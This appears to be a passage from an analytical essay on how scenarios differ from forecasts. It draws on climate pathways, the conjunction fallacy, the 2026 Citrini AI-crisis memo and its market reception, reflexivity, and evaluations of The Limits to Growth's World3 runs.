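The essay that quotes their judgement is titled *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*. That title is fair if it refers to emissions, but very high warming is still possible. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could exceed 4 degrees by 2100 under the new high scenario, because scientists are uncertain how the climate will respond.

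The choice of reference scenario also affects how much credit people give to past efforts. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* compares the new medium scenario, with about 2.8 degrees of warming, with two no-policy scenarios. Progress on policy and technology has prevented 1.7 degrees of warming when measured against RCP8.5, but about 0.7 when measured against the average no-policy scenario, which reaches about 3.5 degrees. Treating an extreme scenario as the expected one therefore exaggerated both the danger and the progress.

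### The probability of a story

The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(story) = P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ given *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₆ given *s*₁ to *s*₅)

Suppose the clerk scenario has six steps: software becomes reliable enough to write most invoices, most firms adopt it, they stop replacing clerks who leave, colleges stop teaching the work, contractors let their experienced staff go, and offices can no longer manage without the software. If each step is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If the writer adds that small firms lose the ability first, and this too is 80 percent likely given the other steps, the probability falls to about 21 percent, even though many readers will find the more detailed story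 more convincing.

These figures are easy to get wrong. A contractor would be unlikely to dismiss experienced staff today but might well do so once nearly all its customers had automated. The calculation should use the probability of dismissal after the customers have automated, because using today's probability makes the scenario look too improbable.

A critic can also make any story look improbable by dividing it into more steps. Suppose "most firms adopt the software" starts with a probability of 80 percent. If the critic splits it into "most firms buy it" and "most of the buyers use it" and gives each part 80 percent, the probability of adoption falls to 64 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about firms. Each part would need about 89 percent to keep the total at 80.

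### The probability of a class of outcomes

With 14 steps at 80 percent each, the story's probability would be only about 4 percent. That doesn't make the harm unlikely, because offices could lose the ability to work without software in other ways. Suppose there are five routes, which we distinguish by their main cause:

- Firms hire no juniors, so nobody learns the work.
- Clerks keep their jobs but get out of practice.
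- Firms send the work abroad, to companies that then automate it.
- Software makers adopt invoice formats that people can't read.
- Tax rules become so complicated that only software can apply them.

If a harm could come about by five routes, each with a 4 percent chance, and only one can be the main cause, the harm has a 20 percent chance. Refuting a story about one route lowers that to 16 percent. Someone who hears only that story may conclude that the harm has a 4 percent chance, or none once the story is refuted.

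Van Vuuren similarly told Hausfather that the specific scenario RCP6.0 was not necessarily more likely than any other, but that heating of about 6 to 7 watts per square metre might be, because many more combinations of conditions lead to it. Population could grow fast and the economy slowly, or the other way round, or both could grow at a medium rate. Reaching 8.5 watts takes a rarer combination, such as rapid economic growth that relies heavily on fossil fuels.

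Adding up routes can also exaggerate a danger. A writer who lists another five vague possibilities and gives each 4 percent raises the total to 40 percent without any new evidence. The probabilities can be added only if the routes are mutually exclusive. If firms hired no juniors and the remaining clerks also got out of practice, the harm would happen only once, but adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

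The routes may also depend on the same condition. Suppose none of the five is possible unless AI keeps improving, which has a 50 percent chance. If the overall chance of the harm is still 20 percent, it must be 40 percent if AI keeps improving and zero if it doesn't. A ministry that knew this would follow AI progress closely, because news about it could double the ministry's estimate of the risk or reduce it to zero.

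### Ranges

An analyst who can't defend a single probability can give a range, which decision theorists call an imprecise probability. If each of the six steps in the clerk story is between 70 and 90 percent likely, the whole story is between 12 and 53 percent likely. Modest uncertainty about each step adds up to a wide range for the story, which the single figure of 26 percent doesn't show.

A wide range of probabilities can still be enough to choose between policies. Lempert and colleagues give the example of one policy that beats another whenever high climate sensitivity is more likely than low. People who accept that high sensitivity is more likely could agree on the policy without agreeing on how much more likely it is.

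But the ends of a range need support too. If nobody can defend an estimate of 26 percent, a range of 12 to 53 percent may be no easier to defend, and readers may just take the middle. When little is known, a range of 1 to 90 percent is honest. It would not help a ministry choose a budget, but it would show that the experts have no useful estimate. Leaving out the number would not make that clear.

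### Conditional forecasts

The Government Office for Science gave no likelihoods for the five AI scenarios in its report. This was reasonable for the full stories, since their probabilities would apply to a Britain whose government does nothing about AI for years. But the office did make some forecasts in words. It expected the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated and considered it likely that AI systems would operate more autonomously by 2030.

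The office also groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Unlike the stories, these three trajectories exclude one another, so experts could give them probabilities once someone had defined where each begins and ends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has asked its panel how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are.

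To estimate the probability of a social harm from the probability of rapid progress, an analyst also needs the probability of the harm under each kind of progress. The table gives invented numbers for the chance that, by 2040, offices will have lost the ability to work without software. The numbers are based on the assumption that a sudden take-off would alarm some offices into keeping their skills.

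| AI progress | Chance of the harm if this happens | First reader's odds | Second reader's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Continues | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Takes off | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of the harm** | | **19.5%** | **15.5%** |

Each overall figure is the sum, across the scenarios, of the reader's probability for the scenario multiplied by the chance of the harm in it. For the first reader, the sum is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.195. The second reader thinks a slowdown is twice as likely as the first does, but their overall estimates of the harm differ by only four percentage points. In this example, they would learn more by studying offices than by arguing about the speed of AI. The result would be different if the harm were nearly certain after a take-off and nearly impossible otherwise.

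The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this combination of methods. It advises governments to use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" rather than plan around a single estimate. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the report recommends that governments prepare for different AI futures in the same way. It suggests choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly those nobody has prepared for.

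Officials who follow this advice will still need probabilities. No government can prepare for every plausible and consequential scenario, so officials will have to rank them, and Schneider's asteroid example shows why they can't rank by the size of the harm alone. Sarma and colleagues accept that some forecasts have predictive value, such as those based on trends in computing power. They object mainly to treating uncertain figures as precise.

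They also want forecasts that show what a decision would change. If a ministry hears only that a harm has a 20 percent chance, it can't tell whether any policy would lower that chance. Suppose instead that forecasters give the harm a 25 percent chance if AI progress continues and the ministry does nothing, and 10 percent if clerks work without the software one day a month. The ministry can then see that forecasters expect the policy to lower the chance by 15 percentage points.

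Like projections, conditional forecasts are hard to check when their conditions don't come true. If the ministry introduces practice days everywhere, nobody will learn whether 25 percent was a good estimate for the case without them. If it introduces them in a randomly chosen half of the offices, it can compare the two halves, at least for harms that appear within a single office.

Wording the event precisely matters as much as the number. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and when all human labour would be automated. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart, although the two events sound alike. Asking about the same event in different ways can also change the answer by 10 to 15 years. A scenario event such as "people lose influence over the economy" is vaguer than either event in the survey.

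A scenario writer can avoid such vagueness by giving a dated probability estimate for a defined class of outcomes instead of for the story itself. If each of the five routes in the clerk example has a 2 to 8 percent chance, the estimate might read: *As of October 2026, if AI keeps improving and the government does nothing, there is a 10 to 40 percent chance that by 2040 most large offices will be unable to send out a week's invoices without their software.* A reader who disagrees can then challenge one of the routes, the condition or the range.

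## Why are scenarios mistaken for forecasts?

Readers may forget a carefully worded estimate, such as the one about a week's invoices, and remember only the story that came with it. They may then treat the story as a claim about what will happen, even if its author said it wasn't one. One cause, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, is that thinking an event through tends to make it seem more likely.

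### Detail makes a story convincing

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports an average estimate of 0.47 percent for both and 0.14 percent for the suspension.

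The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, while the other group had to think of one themselves. The gap was smaller when the reason was easy to guess. Forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent on its own and at 0.36 percent when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that anyone who imagines such a drop already thinks of high prices.

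Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the groups may have erred as much by underrating the bare event as by overrating the story. Someone who reads a single scenario also has no simpler version to compare it with. The story more than tripled the estimate, but the forecasters still thought it very unlikely, so they overrated it without taking it for a forecast.

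Some critics suspected that people in such experiments understand "probable" as something like "believable". Ashley Sides, Daniel Osherson and colleagues tested this in *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy* (2002) by having participants bet on events. A bet on two events together wins less often than a bet on either alone, whatever "probable" means. Participants made the error about as often when betting as when judging probabilities, so misunderstanding the word can't be the whole explanation. Most later studies used students or volunteers, so there is less evidence on how strongly detail affects professionals.

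### Events that are easy to imagine

Even a story that people make up themselves can change what they expect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that the first group thought a Carter victory more likely than the second did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

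Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

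Slow harms, like the inflamed liver, are probably hard to picture, so readers may underrate a harm such as a gradual loss of clerical skill. A writer can fix this by adding a dramatic event. Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating damage, for example, ends in a blackout across three continents. But readers may then remember the blackout and watch for a sudden disaster.

### What scenario exercises do to experts

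Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades testing political experts' forecasts, also tested whether scenario exercises improved them. He had experts think through different ways the futures of Canada and Japan could unfold, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. He reports in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the exercises led experts to give many of the outcomes higher probabilities, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas, who were generally the better forecasters, than among those committed to one big theory.

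For *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker asked business students for ranges within which they expected uncertain quantities to fall. The ranges generally became wider after the students had worked with scenarios, which was an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Extreme scenarios that the students found implausible could make the ranges narrower.

Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results are compatible because they measured different things. Suppose a manager with 100 clerks expects to have 90 to 110 in 2030. After reading several scenarios, she widens this range to 60 to 120, which is sensible if the scenarios showed her something she had overlooked. If someone then asks her separately how likely a large fall, a small fall, no change and growth are, she may answer 30, 40, 40 and 20 percent, which add up to 130 percent even though each answer seems reasonable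 to her.

Students and political experts may also differ from people planning real investments. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with transport planners and found that using scenarios did not generally raise or lower their confidence. However, the planners judged an investment more favourably if it did well in the scenario they had considered, and they came to prefer more flexible investments. Scenario planners usually hope for a preference for flexibility, but the scenario's effect on how investments are judged gives whoever chooses it some influence over the decision.

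### The Citrini memo

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an essay called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, had developed the idea with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. The introduction, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and states its sole purpose as modeling a relatively underexplored possibility. Citrini hoped to better prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but very bad outcomes.

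After this introduction, the essay becomes a memo dated June 2028 that looks back on the crisis. US unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak of October 2026.

In the memo's central loop, as quoted in *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (Kanchwala, 2026), AI improves, so companies need fewer workers and lay off office staff. These workers then spend less, which squeezes companies' profits. The companies respond by investing more in AI, and AI improves again. Citrini called this "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake", but the loop is reinforcing. Systems researchers use "negative feedback" for a balancing loop, the kind the memo says is missing here.

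In the scenario, defaults spread the damage to the financial system. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, professionals who have lost high salaries default on their mortgages, which are part of a $13 trillion market. Software companies default too, because their customers now use AI to write programs they used to rent. Output keeps growing, but the gains go to the owners of computing power and never reach ordinary consumers. Citrini called this "Ghost GDP".

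The memo also names companies that could lose their business as middlemen. The economist Paul Krugman quotes the passage on food delivery in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. In it, AI makes delivery apps so easy to write that dozens of new ones appear, paying drivers 90 to 95 percent of the delivery fee, and DoorDash's profit margin shrinks to almost nothing. A passage like this would illustrate the Istanbul experiment's finding, because such a detailed story is much easier to believe than the general claim that AI will hurt some middlemen, even though it is less probable.

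### The rebuttals

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days with a report by its strategist Frank Flight. According to Lichtenberg's summary, Flight pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year before and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". These figures are evidence against the claim that the collapse has begun, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028, especially since the economy in the memo looks healthy at first.

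Flight also argued that several things would slow the loop. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then level off. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power, whose price would rise with demand until people were cheaper than AI for some tasks. Profits also don't disappear, since their owners spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. In Flight's view, demand could collapse as the memo describes only if income from labour collapsed and the owners of capital spent nothing.

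This last point is right about a total collapse, but a smaller fall in demand requires much less. Suppose AI moves $100 billion from wages to profits. If the workers would have spent $90 billion of it, and the owners spend or invest only $70 billion, demand falls by $20 billion unless something makes up the difference. Krugman expects that something would, because where AI makes goods cheaper, other people's real incomes rise and they spend more. He could see AI causing a recession only if the losers carried so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs, and he saw no evidence of this. The memo's candidates for such debt are mortgages and software loans, so economists can measure what is in dispute.

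Governments can also slow disruption. A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* argued that a central bank would quickly cut interest rates to zero and that, if this was not enough, the government would redistribute income to consumers. These objections weaken the memo even as a scenario because, like the accounts of gradual disempowerment, it needs a reason why the usual remedies would fail.

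Lichtenberg reports that the analyst Paul Kedrosky replied in Citrini's favour by pointing to the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. If that happened again, workers could lose out for decades without any crash, and investors might do quite well. This doesn't support a 38 percent fall in share prices, but it does suggest that the memo's critics could be right to reject the crisis and still not have addressed gradual disruption.

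### How far did the memo move the market?

On Monday, 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by 1.0 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 1.7 percent. Shares in several companies named in the memo fell much further. Kanchwala says that the memo "directly contributed" to the sell-off, while Krugman says only that it may have played a role. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) says that the dip may have been the first one caused partly by self-published fiction.

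Investors had plenty of other news to react to. President Trump had announced on Saturday that he would raise a new tariff from 10 to 15 percent, and the Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026) begins with this. Both that report and the Reuters report *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* (Virginia Business, 2026) describe fears about AI, but neither mentions Citrini. The table lists some of the day's falls alongside other possible causes. The figures for the companies named in the memo come from a CNN report carried by KQ2, a local television station.

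| Share or index | Fall | Named in the memo? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | | Tariffs, and fears about AI that predate the memo |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Yes | Existing worries about loans to software companies |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | Financial shares fell more than any other sector |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | General fear of competition from AI |
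| IBM | 13.2% | | An Anthropic tool for updating old banking software |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | | An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | | A snowstorm that grounded flights |

IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since 2000, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. The fall followed Anthropic's announcement that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use.

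A fall of 1 percent would not have been remarkable without the memo. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell by 1.6 percent on 12 February, ten days before Citrini published the memo, as investors sold companies that AI might harm.

The timing suggests that the memo contributed to the fall, but the evidence is unclear. McLean (2026), in *Will AI Doom Us All?*, writes that the market lost about $700 billion, almost all of it in the first hour of trading, after the memo had spread online over the weekend. But the tariff news came out the same weekend, so an early fall fits both explanations. The Associated Press also reports that stocks were briefly up during the morning, which is hard to reconcile with a loss concentrated in the first hour. And the $700 billion was the whole market's loss, including that of companies hurt by snow and tariffs.

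The best evidence for the memo's influence is that the companies it named fell six to nine times as far as the index. But Citrini named them because they looked vulnerable to AI, and investors had already been selling such companies for weeks. Reporters also tend to pick out the named companies that fell most.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how easily the same fall in share prices can be attributed to two different causes. It treats the movements in 31 companies' shares around 24 February as a response to Anthropic's news about COBOL. Relative to a control group of software companies, shares in firms that maintain old computer systems fell by 6.4 percent, and shares in a group of financial firms that use such systems, including American Express, fell by 2.6 percent. But the study adds up returns from the day before to the day after, which includes 23 February, so it can't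 separate the effect of Anthropic's news from that of Citrini's memo. It describes its results as exploratory.

A better test would compare the share price of each company in the memo with that of a similar company Citrini left out, such as another card issuer or delivery service, and check whether a gap opened as the memo spread. The memo probably pushed down some of the shares it named, but without that comparison the size of the effect is unknown. The memo could account for anything from very little to most of the fall in the whole index.

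Market conditions also affected how much influence a pessimistic story could have. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that so many investors had bet on AI growth, at such high prices, that a credible alternative story was enough to make them sell. If so, the same memo might have had no effect in a calmer month.

### Did investors believe it?

Even if the memo caused the whole fall, investors need not have taken it for a forecast. Suppose shares would be worth a third less if the scenario came true. An investor who raises their estimate of its probability by three percentage points should then value the shares about 1 percent lower. Investors who expected the crisis would have demanded a far larger discount. Some investors may have believed none of it and sold only because they expected others to sell.

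Some of the commentary is better evidence of confusion. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) omits the scenario label from its headline, "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Lichtenberg calls the essay hypothetical but also writes that Citrini "predicts" a bloodbath in private credit. In a copy of the LessWrong discussion, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one reader notes that the memo is about an unlikely risk, but another comment still says that "they are predicting specifically".

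These readers had some grounds for their mistake. The economy could go wrong in many ways, and a respected firm had chosen to write 7,000 words about one of them. Citrini had built its reputation on spotting good investments early, and it promises subscribers that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" People who pay for such advice can reasonably infer that Citrini takes a scenario seriously. They knew from the label that Citrini wasn't predicting the crisis, but not whether it thought the chance was one in five or one in a thousand.

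Traders soon supplied a number. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, opened a market on whether the "Citrini scenario" would happen before July 2028. The price first implied a chance of about 10 percent, and by March it was over 30 percent. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* gives the rules, under which at least three of these five things must happen:

- Unemployment exceeds 10 percent.
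- The S&P 500 falls by more than 30 percent from its level when the market opened.
- Home values fall by more than 10 percent in a year in any of six large cities.
- Labour's share of national income falls below 50 percent.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

None of the prediction market's conditions is about AI. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 would have met those on share prices, home values and consumer prices, so another ordinary crisis could make the "Citrini scenario" come true without AI causing any layoffs. The market does turn a story into a checkable forecast, but a price of 30 percent doesn't mean the memo has a 30 percent chance of being right.

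### Scenarios that change what they describe

A published scenario can affect the events it describes. Social scientists call this reflexivity. In the classic example, from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), customers hear a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $110 million in assets, with $10 million in cash and the rest in loans. It can pay everyone if it has time to collect the loans. Then a rumour leads depositors to withdraw $60 million at once. The bank pays out its cash and has to raise the other $50 million by quickly selling loans at 80 cents on the dollar, which uses up $62.5 million of its loans. It now has $37.5 million in loans and owes $40 million, so it is insolvent. The rumour was false when it started, but a depositor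 who ignored it would have lost money.

Jedlička applies Merton's argument to AI, holding that people will respond to what they believe AI is doing as well as to what it does. For example, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused it. He calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by people expecting a technological breakthrough, possibly before it arrives.

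A scenario can make the outcome it describes more or less likely. Jedlička's historical example is Marx, whose analysis of class conflict gave workers' movements ideas to organise around but also prompted their opponents to organise. The clerk scenario could hasten the loss of skill by putting school-leavers off the trade, or prevent it by persuading a ministry to pay for regular practice without the software. If a warning prevents the outcome it describes, the scenario is also harder to evaluate afterwards.

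A scenario can bring itself about only if people's reactions are among its causes, which is not true of a volcanic eruption. The Citrini memo includes some such causes, since people who fear for their jobs may spend less, and lenders who fear for software companies may refuse to renew their loans. A fall in share prices alone does not work like a bank run, in which each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives other customers more reason to hurry. Cheaper shares attract buyers, and DoorDash can deliver as many meals as it could before its share price fell. One bad day on the stock market is therefore poor evidence that the memo's scenario had begun to bring itself about.

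Jedlička uses illustrative cases to show that such effects are possible, but we can't tell from them how large the effects would be for AI. An author can still consider in advance which readers could make the harm worse by acting on the story, and tell them what else they could do.

### Ways to present a scenario

Publishing several contrasting scenarios together makes it harder to mistake one for the expected future, and Schoemaker's results suggest that it can also widen readers' views. But Tetlock's results suggest that readers may overrate every scenario in the set, so anyone who asks them for probabilities should list mutually exclusive outcomes and have the answers add up to 100 percent. A week after the Citrini memo, the bank Citi published nine scenarios in Citi Research's *Wildcards* (2026) and said that none was among its base cases. This gives readers more context than Citrini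 did, though nobody has shown that it changed how they understood the scenarios. A journalist could also still report only the most alarming of the nine.

Better evidence supports arguing against a story. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in *Multiple Explanation* (1995) that people who explain how an outcome could come about tend to overrate its likelihood, and that they do so less if they also explain a plausible alternative. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong opinions on capital punishment to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but they were less biased when asked to consider how they would have judged each study if its results had pointed the other way.

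Participants in both experiments had to do the thinking themselves, and reading someone else's counterargument may have less effect. A scenario writer could therefore ask readers to stop and think of a way the harm might not happen, then print the best case against the scenario. Citrini's readers got that case from Citadel and Krugman, but only after many of them had traded.

Stating a scenario's assumptions lets readers see at once what they have to believe, though there is little evidence that it stops them from overrating the story. Citrini's memo could have stated its assumptions that computing power stays cheap as demand grows, that the winners spend much less than the losers did, and that central banks and governments fail to make up the difference. Its critics spent a week working these out.

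Authors can also give their own probability estimate separately from the story. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC reports that used phrases such as "very likely". Their interpretations were closer to what the IPCC meant when the sentences also gave the probabilities as numbers. The study tested single sentences, so the result may not apply to long narratives. Still, suppose Citrini had opened with this line (the figure is invented): *We think there is a 3 percent chance that AI will push US unemployment above 10 percent by June 2028, and this story imagines that it does.* A journalist could have quoted it, and a headline announcing the crisis would have been plainly wrong.

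Citrini relied on a disclaimer, but the experiments closest to this case suggest that disclaimers alone are weak. In *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people a real psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain an event in the patient's later life, such as a suicide. Explaining the event made people think it more likely, even when they had known from the start that it was hypothetical. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave people a story about a murder in a shopping mall and told some it was fact and others it was fiction. The label made no detectable difference to how much the story affected their beliefs.

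Neither experiment tested a long scenario with "not a prediction" printed at the top, and no published experiment seems to have done so. The Citrini case doesn't show whether the label works, because nobody knows how readers would have reacted to the same memo without it. Any publisher with a mailing list could test this by sending some subscribers the story alone, others the story with a disclaimer, and others the story with a disclaimer, the case against it and the authors' probability. It would then ask all of them, and a group who had read nothing, how likely they think the outcome is.

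## Can a scenario turn out to be wrong?

A scenario contains narrow claims that people can check, even though the absence of the harm it describes doesn't refute the story as a whole. If US unemployment is still low in June 2028, for example, Citrini can reply that it never predicted a crisis. Sceptics conclude that no evidence could ever show a scenario to be wrong, because every scenario writer can give this answer, but the answer doesn't apply to the narrower claims. The table gives an example of each kind for the clerk scenario.

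| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting fact | Most large firms already write some invoices with software | A survey finds that few do |
| If-then claim | If software writes most of a firm's invoices, the firm stops replacing clerks who leave | Firms that automated early are still hiring clerks |
| Causal mechanism | Clerks who only supervise software get out of practice | After years of supervising, they write invoices by hand as well as ever |
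| Dated forecast | In 2030, the United States has fewer than two million general office clerks | The 2030 count is higher |

An if-then claim can appear to hold even if the mechanism behind it is wrong. For example, firms that automate might stop hiring clerks because a recession began in the same year, in which case the same software would have little effect on hiring in a boom. A wrong mechanism is also a more serious error than a wrong starting fact or a missed date. The author can correct a starting fact and check whether the story still follows, and a missed date may only mean that the process is slower than expected. If the mechanism is wrong, the author needs another reason to expect the harm.

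### What *The Limits to Growth* claimed

*The Limits to Growth*, a bestseller from 1972, can now be compared with more than fifty years of events. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, business people and officials. Its computer model, World3, calculates how population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources affect one another between 1900 and 2100. Population and industry grow through reinforcing feedback, since more people have more children and some of what factories produce is used to build more factories. Scarce land, shrinking resources and pollution limit growth, but some of these effects are delayed by decades. The economy can therefore grow beyond what it can sustain and then shrink sharply, a pattern called overshoot and collapse.

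The book presented twelve runs of the model with different assumptions. Later researchers have mostly compared these four with data:

| Run | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Physical, economic and social relationships stay as they were from 1900 to 1970 | Resources run short, and the system collapses around the middle of the 21st century |
| Doubled resources | The same, with twice the resources | Pollution causes the collapse |
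| Comprehensive technology | Practically unlimited resources, 75 percent recycling, much less pollution, doubled crop yields, birth control for all | Collapse comes late in the century |
| Stabilized world | Better technology, two-child families and limits on material consumption | No collapse |

*The Limits to Growth* warned that its graphs were predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word" (quoted in Turner, 2008, *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*). But it also made the strong claim that if the world kept pursuing growth without major changes, growth would end before 2100, most likely in collapse.

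Many critics attacked a forecast that the book doesn't contain. Three economists wrote in *The New York Times* in 1972 that every simulation ended in collapse, but the stabilized world run does not. In 2002, the United Nations Environment Programme said the book had concluded that the world would collapse by 2000, but the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every run. Turner also criticises Bjørn Lomborg and others for quoting how long known mineral reserves would last while ignoring the next column of the same table, which allowed for larger reserves.

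The economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow made a better objection, which is that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more and manufacturers switch to something else. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, replies to critics of this kind that some runs already include very optimistic assumptions about technology. But this doesn't answer the objection to the standard run, which is meant to represent business as usual. If prices bring about substitution without any special effort, the standard run should include it.

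At least one starting assumption in the standard run was also wrong. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the run had assumed. By then he expected pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth, as in the run with doubled resources.

### Thirty years of data

Turner compared the standard, comprehensive technology and stabilized world runs with data for 1970 to 2000, which the model's builders could not have used. The standard run fitted best. In 2000, it was within about 5 percent of the data on food per person, and within about 15 percent on both industrial output per person and pollution, which Turner measured by the increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1900. The comprehensive technology run gave people far more services, such as health and education, than they actually had. *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner,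 2014) found that the standard run still agreed well with about forty years of data.

Some of the agreement was luck, because the standard run's errors in birth and death rates cancelled out, which made its population figures right. The comprehensive technology run matched the population even better.

The more serious limitation is that the data cover only the period of growth. In World3, extracting resources takes a constant 5 percent of industrial capital until nearly half the resources are gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60 percent when a quarter of the resources remain, which leaves the rest of the economy short of investment. Turner estimated that between 76 and 91 percent of the world's energy resources remained in 2000, so this rise had not yet begun. Pollution had reached two or three times its 1970 level, but in the model it must reach about forty times its 1970 level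 before life expectancy falls by 10 percent.

Turner argues that a fundamental flaw in World3 would probably have spread through the model and spoiled its match with the data. The argument is reasonable for the parts of the model that were already active. But resources had not yet run low, so a mistake about what happens when they do could not have spoiled the match. Turner accepts that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or good independent evidence for the model's thresholds.

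### Why several runs fit the same data

Herrington repeated the comparison with data available in 2019 and a 2004 version of World3. She compared four runs with data on ten variables. For each variable, the closest fit was the run that best matched the data, provided it stayed within set margins. If runs tied, each was counted. Comprehensive technology was closest for seven variables, doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and stabilized world for three. For two variables, no run qualified.

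These counts don't show that the world is following the comprehensive technology run. They add up to 22 for ten variables because so many runs tied. Herrington explains that the doubled resources and comprehensive technology runs hardly differ before 2020, and that a single new data point could change which run is closest. For human welfare, all four runs were within 4 percent of the data.

A simple example shows how such ties arise. Two economies each use one unit of a resource this year, and their use grows by 4 percent a year. One has 100 units in the ground and the other has 200. As in World3, extraction becomes expensive only when half the resource is gone.

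After *n* years, each economy has used (1.04ⁿ − 1)/0.04 units. The total reaches 50 after about 28 years and 100 after about 41. For the first 28 years, the two economies produce identical figures for output, investment and consumption, so no statistical method could use those figures to tell them apart. Then the first gets into trouble, while the second has another 13 years of growth. An observer could tell them apart earlier only by measuring what is left in the ground.

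Data can favour one run over another only if the runs lead us to expect different data. Decades of close agreement with the standard run are good evidence against another run only if that run should have looked different by now. Comparing runs with data also can't show whether the team chose the right ones. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026), a preprint, highlights the value judgements built into that choice.

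### A recalibration with a date

Another approach is to adjust the model to fit the data better. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to vary 35 of World3's parameters and bring the model closer to eight sets of data. Their measure of error, roughly the typical gap between model and data relative to the size of the data, was 18 percent lower than in the standard run. The recalibrated model still shows a collapse caused by resource depletion, which Nebel and colleagues place between 2024 and 2030.

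A better fit doesn't always mean a better model. The recalibration raised the fraction of people who take part in the labour force from 0.75 to an impossible 1.02, and it worsened the fit for human welfare. When the search started with doubled resources, it ended with a different resource estimate and a slightly smaller error, so the data did not determine the world's initial resources. Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fits slightly better than the one with doubled resources, whereas Herrington found the opposite with the same version of the model.

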